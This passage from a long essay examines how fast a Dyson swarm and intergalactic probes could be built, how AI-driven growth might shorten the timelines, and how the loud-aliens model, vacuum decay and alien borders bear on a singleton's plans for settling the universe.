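4. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the digging speeds up.

Dismantling Mercury and turning it into a Dyson swarm around the Sun would take 31 years and 85 days, with nearly all the digging in the last four years. The swarm's mirrors would average half a millimeter thick. The energy needed to pull Mercury apart against its own gravity is only what the Sun gives off in 80 minutes.

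The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as long rows of magnets, which fling probes toward other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram payload that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds everything else. Armstrong and Sandberg compare it to an acorn, which can weigh one gram and grows into a much larger tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Most of the probe's weight is its braking rocket. They would launch two probes toward each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99% of light speed, because dust would destroy most of the fast ones.

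| Braking method | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies in reach | Launch time | Launch time with a 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| Expansion of the universe alone | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

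The six hours in the title come from the fusion design. Its 1.5 billion probes need 1.4 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in an hour. The launch takes six hours because the swarm captures a third of the sunlight and the launchers waste half of that.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. They say that reaching galaxies outside the Local Group would become difficult if space contained ten times as many large dust grains. The payload matters even more, because with a 500-tonne factory, their upper limit, the launches would take centuries or millennia.

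The first probe matters more to a singleton than the last, and launching it wouldn't require a complete Dyson swarm. A single 35-tonne fission probe would take about as much energy to launch as the world now uses in 19 months. The swarm could supply that much every day when it was about a ten-billionth complete. At the average growth rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, it would reach that point after 12 or 13 years, less than halfway through construction, and a singleton would need control by then.

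Their plan also leaves most stars open to rivals for a long time. One working probe reaches each galaxy and then has to spread through it, which could take 100,000 years. A competitor that left 10,000 years later at the same speed, but sent a probe to every star, would still reach most of them first. By Armstrong and Sandberg's count of stars, that would take about 250 billion probes for a galaxy like ours, about one and a half times as many as the antimatter plan launches in all.

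### Why the building time could be 4 years or 230

The 31-year timeline depends mostly on how long it takes to turn rock into working collectors. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a square meter of collector near Mercury gathers enough energy in under three days to lift the rock for another square meter. In the five years it takes to process a batch of rock, the same square meter gathers enough energy to lift the rock for nearly 700. The swarm has to grow by a factor of about 4 × 10^16, or 55 doublings, which is an average of seven months each over 31 years. If processing took one year instead of five, the project would take about a decade.

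Jordan Stone rebuilt this model with different assumptions, such as mining asteroids instead of Mercury and placing the collectors closer to the Sun. He estimates that a swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build and that construction could start between 2035 and 2060. When a reader asked where the range came from, Stone said he had not published the model and people should treat the figure as his subjective opinion.

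The reader thought it could be much quicker. Mercury weighs roughly 10^23 kilograms, so an industry that started with 10^9 kilograms of machinery would have to grow by a factor of 10^14 to match the planet's mass, which takes about 47 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time for 47 doublings |
|---|---|
| One week | 11 months |
| One month | 4 years |
| Seven months | 27 years |
| One year | 47 years |
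| Five years | Over 230 years |

In reply, Stone described the five-year processing step as essentially the doubling time in Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, and called it extremely conservative. The step could be shorter, as he said, but it isn't the doubling time. If the industry doubled only every five years, dismantling Mercury would take more than two centuries. Stone suggested that turning asteroid rock into collectors might take days or weeks, and that the limit might instead be a scarce material needed for computers or spacecraft engines.

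He also objected that Armstrong and Sandberg leave out the infrastructure. This is a serious omission, because the diggers, launchers and refineries would have to multiply as fast as the mirrors. Another reader thought today's space-mining researchers were as far from a self-replicating factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant. All the figures in the table start from a first factory that can already copy itself, and nobody has built one.

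### How advanced AI could shorten the wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They use a standard formula from the economics of growth:

*g* = α*S*^λ / *A*^β

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is the amount of research effort, *A* is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ is less than 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The equation divides by *A*^β because people find the easy ideas first.

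With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold to make progress ten times faster. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to keep that pace as ideas got harder to find. The total increase over ten years would be about 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could increase research effort far more than that. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold every year, or about 10-million-fold in a decade, which yields more than 300 years of progress.

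The ten years begin when AI matches human researchers. The progress made in them would fall well short of Armstrong and Sandberg's "few millennia". The decade would be enough to develop self-replicating factories if they were 200 years away at the ordinary pace, but not if they were 2,000 years away. The need for experiments could also slow progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if laboratories and equipment didn't grow at all, the amount of AI thinking would have to grow 43% faster to keep the same pace.

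Factories could then multiply without waiting for human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects this to happen in three phases. People would first work under AI direction, then robots would replace them, and finally tiny machines might double their numbers in days or weeks. The paper estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from data on American industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a $100,000 robot doing the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year would pay for itself in less than six months.

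Energy limits how fast such an economy could grow. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day. The panel needs ten days to generate the energy used to build it, so even if nothing else limited growth and all the power went into new panels, capacity would double about once a week. Binder has designed a minimal solar power system that could double within weeks, but the design is for Earth, where ore, water and factories are already available.

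*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, argues that forecasters have worked hard on how capable AI might become but have hardly asked how difficult particular inventions are. Epoch AI wants researchers to choose one technology, such as a self-replicating interstellar probe, state what the AI can do, and estimate how long the work would take. It could think of only one public example, Binder's solar design. Engineers have sometimes foreseen inventions this way. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, and a liquid-fueled rocket got there 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful predictions and that the failures might look much worse.

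In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder argues that competition would make it hard for any country to hold back from rapid growth. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder objected that he had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but said little about how likely it is. The seven-month and one-year doubling times likewise show what physics and known machinery allow, but are little evidence of whether people would choose to grow that fast.

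### Where things stand at the end of 2026

AI is moving faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse expected. In March 2025 they noted that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, and that AI might automate many month-long tasks within three to six years. In November 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the doubling time on its tasks, which are mostly software, had fallen to about 3.6 months. Public models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. At that pace, they would reach tasks that take a working month before the end of 2027. Binder says that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

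Industry in space has barely begun. Companies have made small batches of drug crystals in orbit. A NASA instrument on Mars made 122 grams of oxygen from the planet's air, and Japanese and American probes have brought back about 127 grams of rock from the asteroids Ryugu and Bennu. Nobody has landed a working machine on Mercury.

The price of launching from Earth is probably not the main obstacle. At the swarm's average weight per square kilometer, Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometer of panels would weigh about 3,900 tonnes. Launching it to low Earth orbit would cost about $8 billion at around $2,000 a kilogram, roughly the price on a full Falcon Heavy. Landing it on Mercury would cost many times more. A large government could still pay for that, but no government could buy, at any price, the factory that would use the power to build copies of itself.

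Forecasts of interstellar flight have a poor record. In 2008 the physicist Tibor Pacher bet that someone would launch a true interstellar mission by 6 December 2025, according to Centauri Dreams' *Betting on an Interstellar Future* (2008), but no one did. More recent forecasters have been cautious. In late 2025, the 83 people who had answered Jgalt's *Will a von Neumann probe be launched before 2050?* (2020) on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at 10%. The 46 who had answered will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (2024) put the chance of that at 0.3%. On a related question, 40 people gave a 0.8% chance that, five years after AGI, some other spacecraft would have overtaken Voyager 1 as the farthest from Earth.

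The Voyager figure is weak evidence about interstellar launches in general, because a craft that left on the day AGI arrived would have to average about 180 kilometers per second, nearly 11 times Voyager's speed, to pass Voyager 1 within five years. The 0.3% is harder to dismiss. It is hard to reconcile with Stone's view that construction could start as early as 2035, unless AGI arrives well before then. But both sets of forecasts predate the advances of 2026, and few people forecast carefully on a question that might not be settled for decades. The 10% for 2050 seems more useful, and it is high enough that waiting until 2045 to design an enforcer looks reckless.

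### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

Stone divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, someone might gain control of Earth through advanced AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone might gain control of the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm. If nobody does that either, several powers would race for the galaxy. He guesses that about 70% of the long-term future depends on the first stage, 30% on the second, and almost none on the third.

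Stone compares two rivals around 2040, one that sends a ship to Alpha Centauri to build a swarm there and one that builds a swarm around the Sun. He expects the second to win because it can send probes across the galaxy sooner and can interfere with any laser that the first uses to push its ship.

A small head start in building the swarm could be decisive. If industry doubles every *T* years, a lead of *L* years makes the leader 2^(*L*/*T*) times as large as its rival. A one-year lead makes it twice as large if doubling takes a year, and about 4,000 times as large if doubling takes a month. Stone calculates that after four years of growth the leader's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area, so a rival starting then would need $40 billion to match a $500 million investment. He adds that the leader could pass off its early work as asteroid mining, and that whoever built closest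 to the Sun could shade everyone else's collectors. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that followers would also have to lift equipment out of Earth's gravity, while the leader would already be in space.

One reader doubted that the second stage would matter much, because growth on Earth might already have given one power an unbeatable lead. Humanity now produces energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so production can double at most 13 times before growth has to move off the planet. If it doubled every year, a country one year ahead would still be only twice as large as its rival after 13 doublings. But growth might speed up as machines improved. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, an economy grows as *e*^(*t*²), and a country one year ahead is 20 times as large as its rival after one year and 150 times as large after two. If growth accelerates anything like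 this, the contest would probably be decided on Earth. Another reader expected rivals to avoid such gaps, because no country with the technology would wait a year to start using it.

A power that won out over its rivals on Earth or in the solar system could become a singleton before anyone had launched a fast ship, and then decide when launches began. If no power did, the deadline for establishing control would depend on when the least cautious of several powers launched, since each would have enough energy to send probes by itself.

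Even a winner could not put off launching probes forever. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that as a civilization's energy supply grows, smaller and smaller groups within it will be able to send out their own probes, including religious groups, criminals and people fleeing oppression. If such a group flew fast enough toward the edge of the reachable universe, the expansion of space would prevent anyone from catching it. A mass exodus in every direction would be just as hard to stop. Their remedy is for the dominant power to get everywhere first, with "police probes" that sit unnoticed in most of the universe and prevent unauthorized settlement. Only one or two generations of probes would separate the farthest colony from home, so they think central control would be easier than in Hanson's race of many short hops. But a government that feared escape would have a reason to launch its police probes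 early, perhaps before it had an AI trustworthy enough for the job.

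## What other expanding civilizations would change

Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes would stop settlers from Earth, but they might not stop a civilization that began elsewhere, perhaps a billion years earlier, and was already spreading toward us. A singleton from Earth could control every launch and still meet a neighbor it had never governed. By Bostrom's definition, it would stay a singleton only if that neighbor could not threaten it. If its defenses were nearly perfect, it might remain supreme on its own side of a border, and if the neighbor's defenses were just as good, the border would be permanent.

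### The loud aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate how far away such neighbors are. They call a civilization loud, or "grabby", if it expands fast, lasts a long time and visibly changes the space it controls, and quiet otherwise. In their model, loud civilizations start at random places, spread at a common speed until they meet one another, and keep civilizations like ours from arising in their territory. Its three parameters are the number of unlikely steps on the way to advanced life, the overall rate at which loud civilizations appear, and their expansion speed.

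The number of hard steps is estimated from Earth's history. A "hard step" is one that would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Doubling the available time doubles the chance of completing one hard step, so it multiplies the chance of completing six by 64. On the rare planets where life completes all *n* steps, the average time for each step is the habitable period divided by *n* + 1, and the average time left after the last step is the same. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared after roughly 0.4 billion years, which implies 12.5 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which implies 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

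The model estimates the rate from today's date. It assumes that humanity has some chance of founding a loud civilization within about ten million years, and that our place and time are typical of those where loud civilizations begin. The universe's present age, 13.8 billion years, is then one sample of their starting dates. This holds even if our descendants never expand, just as a visitor to a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high she could jump, without jumping.

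Because we see no loud civilizations, Hanson and colleagues conclude that they expand at more than half the speed of light. According to their model, loud civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and any territory we could see would usually look much larger than the full Moon. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see some. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, their ships arrive soon after the first light from their territory, so they have already taken the planets of almost everyone in a position to see them.

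With these values, each loud civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they will meet a neighbor in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. That neighbor probably won't come from the Milky Way. Quiet civilizations would have to outnumber loud ones by more than 10,000 to one for even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy.

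### Whether we are early enough to need an explanation

The reason to believe in the model's loud aliens is that humanity seems to have appeared very early. Some small stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, and if advanced life takes six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance of producing it. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should therefore appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Loud aliens would remove this puzzle, because if they will soon fill the universe, no new civilizations can appear afterward and our date is ordinary.

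Critics dispute both the hard-steps model and the assumption that long-lived planets are habitable. Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues challenged the model in 2025, arguing that complex life may have appeared when Earth's changing environment first allowed it, without a series of improbable events. Planets around small stars may also be poor homes for life, since many of them always keep one side facing their star and suffer violent flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes life must follow a path like Earth's, and that ocean worlds would avoid most of these problems. But if no planet stays habitable longer than the Sun will shine, then even with six hard steps we could be among the first 10% or so of civilizations, which is hardly surprising enough to require a universe full of aliens as an explanation.

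In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) examine how much people can infer from their own position. They calculate how likely each theory makes it that a particular person exists, with all her memories, and that a random choice among all observers would pick her. On their account, our existence counts only against theories in which nobody would be likely to exist at all. Our orbit around a Sun-like star counts against theories in which small stars host the great majority of observers. But small stars might still host about as many observers as Sun-like stars do, most of them far in the future. Our early date would be evidence against this only if the timing of life around the two kinds of star is linked. If half of all observers live around small stars trillions of years from now, our being early is no more surprising than a coin landing heads.

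There may also be no other civilizations. The usual way to estimate how many exist is to multiply a string of factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord replaced the single guess for each factor with the full range of values that scientists consider possible. They found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe, even if the average estimate of the number of civilizations is high.

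### How a crowded universe could look empty

In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), the physicist S. Jay Olson assumes that expanding civilizations exist and calculates what would follow, using the mathematics of bubbles that form at random points and grow until they fill space. In one example, civilizations expand at half the speed of light and take 100 million years to visibly transform each region they reach. About one new expander appears per billion years in every 100 cubes of space a billion light-years on a side. They would already hold 88% of the universe. In another example, they expand at 94% of the speed of light and would already hold 98.8%, but the territory they have transformed would be visible from only 2.5% of the remaining space.

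Olson's *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018) calls the absence of visible civilizations beyond our galaxy an "extragalactic Fermi paradox". *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) acknowledges that his modeling cannot show whether expanding civilizations are hidden or absent. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, his models put the nearest such civilizations on the order of a billion light-years away.

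Very few launches would be enough to fill the universe. Kipping uses only the launch rate, the probes' speed and the earliest possible launch date, leaving out hard steps. With launches possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and probes flying at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched probes. For probes at nearly the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

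Our survival doesn't show that no other civilization launched a colonization effort, since people could arise only in places that colonizers hadn't reached. Kipping considers giving more weight to theories with more observers. This favors a universe about 63% full, because few launches mean few civilizations and many launches leave little room for new ones. Brewer and colleagues object that this kind of weighting favors crowded universes just for being crowded.

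The empty sky would be weaker evidence that we have no expanding neighbors if expansion were hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that machines might spread without the huge energy use that astronomers look for. Hanson and colleagues accept that their estimate of expansion speed would fail in that case, and suggest searching for faint circular borders in the sky. A singleton would therefore have to plan without knowing whether it had neighbors.

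### How much a singleton could hold

Hanson and colleagues' range of final territories, measured in galaxies, corresponds to spheres with radii of 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years. Olson's half-light-speed example falls within that range, with a civilization starting today ending up with a sphere of about 420 million light-years in radius. A singleton without neighbors could reach out to 16.5 billion light-years, so neighbors would leave it between 1/400,000 and 1/1,300 of the space it might otherwise settle.

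The smaller territory would be easier to govern. Even the largest of these spheres lies well inside the range of two-way contact, which Ord puts at 8.2 billion light-years. Messages would take up to 1.5 billion years, but no part of the territory would start out of contact.

If a singleton permanently kept its people from colonizing space and other civilizations were expanding nearby, it would mostly be leaving space to them. Aliens who expanded as fast as our descendants and would have met them in 200 million years would instead reach Earth in about 400 million. How much would be lost depends on what the aliens would do with the space. If they were much like us morally, little would be lost, but if they were Locusts, nearly everything would be. If nobody else exists, the space would stay empty.

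A temporary delay loses far less territory. If both sides expand at speed *s* and would meet after time *T*, a delay of *d* moves the border from a distance of *sT* to *s*(*T* − *d*/2). The table shows the share of territory lost if neighbors are equally far away in every direction, ignoring the expansion of the universe before contact. The last column uses Ord's estimates of how much space becomes unreachable anyway.

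| Delay | Contact in 200 million years | Contact in 2 billion years | No neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.008% | 0.0008% | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 58% | 7% | 2% |

Neighboring civilizations multiply the loss from a short delay, but a long reflection of 10,000 years would still lose less than a hundredth of a percent of the territory we could settle. That loss would be worth accepting if the delay made a catastrophe even slightly less likely. The main danger is a permanent ban on colonization of the kind Hanson expects.

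Expanding slowly would lose us more territory than starting late. If a nightwatchman's rules against racing held our probes to 90% of the speed of light while our neighbors' probes flew at 99%, our territory would shrink by about 14%, however early we left. In Olson's model, civilizations that expand ten times as fast as others can be 1,000 times rarer and still fill as much of the universe. A singleton can stop its own settlers from racing but not its neighbors, so it may have to let its probes fly faster than it would like.

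### Stone's claim that aliens leave no long-term future

The argument that small risks add up across many settlements also applies to aliens, whom no government on Earth could regulate. Stone concludes that "if aliens exist, there is no long-term future", meaning no galactic civilization that lasts billions of years. He suggests that bubbles of vacuum decay may already be on their way to us.

Joseph Chu, a reader of Stone's post, replied that our survival is evidence against this. Because Earth formed late, other civilizations could be billions of years ahead of ours. Since we are still here, he argued, we may be alone in the galaxy, the hazards may be exaggerated, or benign aliens may be preventing them. Stone answered that survival proves nothing, because only survivors can raise the question. Chu replied that a disaster that could spread no faster than light would leave many regions untouched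 for a long time, and some of these could contain harmless aliens.

Stone is right that survival alone is weak evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit, less than about one such event in a billion years at any given place, avoids his objection because it is based on how late Earth formed. The limit is less reassuring about the future, because it comes from a past in which there may have been few civilizations. If a civilization takes six hard steps to arise, 64 times as many would have appeared by the time the universe is twice its present age as have appeared so far, if there were still empty space for them.

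An empty sky is weak evidence against a deadline for colonization. Hanson and colleagues credit the physicist Adam Brown with suggesting that each loud civilization might trigger vacuum decay soon after it begins. The resulting bubble of destruction would expand at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming, and it would set the same kind of deadline as a fleet of ships. Hanson and colleagues' model would work equally well if some or all of the expanding territories were such bubbles.

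A bubble of vacuum decay that starts today beyond the cosmological horizon will never reach us. Hanson and colleagues estimate that the nearest alien frontier is at least 200 million light-years away, so a bubble that started there today would take at least 200 million years to arrive. But roughly 1,300 to 400,000 civilizations would eventually share the region from which a bubble could reach us. To keep the total risk near 1%, each civilization's chance of ever triggering vacuum decay would have to be below about one in 130,000 if there were 1,300 of them, or one in 40 million if there were 400,000.

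Stone's conclusion therefore holds only if physics allows a hazard nobody can stop and at least one of many other civilizations within range will trigger it. Neither condition has been established. If both are true, controlling our own settlers would do little to save us, though it would still protect other civilizations from them.

### Borders, deterrence and agreement

Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations that meet would fight or keep a peaceful border. The physics of defense favors a border, because the two sides would meet in the space between galaxies. Neither would need to trust or even understand the other, as long as conquest used more resources than it gained. But a border would not prevent cruelty on the far side or vacuum decay.

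Deterrence could protect a border against an enemy that wants to survive. Torres's doubt that victims could identify their attacker matters less here, because a civilization with a few huge neighbors would have few suspects. But retaliation might still arrive millions of years later, and deterrence would fail against anyone willing to trigger vacuum decay, since they would expect to die anyway. Worse, a weaker side might threaten to destroy everything if attacked, and its neighbors' survival would then depend on it never making a mistake.

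An agreement could cover dangers that a border can't stop, but settlers or nightwatchmen at the frontier would have to negotiate it without their home governments. Suppose two frontiers are 100 million light-years apart and each is advancing at half the speed of light. They will meet in 100 million years. A message from one to the other takes 67 million years and the reply another 22 million, so they have time to talk. Either home world might be hundreds of millions of light-years farther back, too far to consult before the frontiers meet. A singleton would therefore need to give its settlers or nightwatchmen instructions before they left. Even a simple rule to respect property would have to specify whether aliens can own galaxies.

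Enforcing the agreement would be harder, because a joint ban on vacuum decay would mean little unless each side could inspect the other's laboratories, in perhaps millions of galaxies. Each side might admit the other's enforcers everywhere, but that would come close to merging them into one singleton. A reader of Stone's post proposed acausal trade instead, in which each side predicts what the other would want and keeps its half of the bargain without communicating. Stone doubts that anyone could rely on this, and sees a good argument that other civilizations would systematically eliminate their rivals. Predicting a mind with a completely separate history would also be much harder than predicting a copy of one's own.

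To avoid having independent neighbors, Stone thinks a trustworthy system of government, once one exists, should probably spread through the reachable universe as fast as possible, so that it can either keep new alien civilizations from emerging or work with them to prevent disasters. It could do nothing about civilizations that already hold territory, but it would meet newcomers within its own territory while they were young and weak. Keeping them from emerging at all would mean treating them the way loud aliens would have treated us. It could instead leave them alone until they were able to endanger others, and then hold them to the same short code as settlers from Earth.
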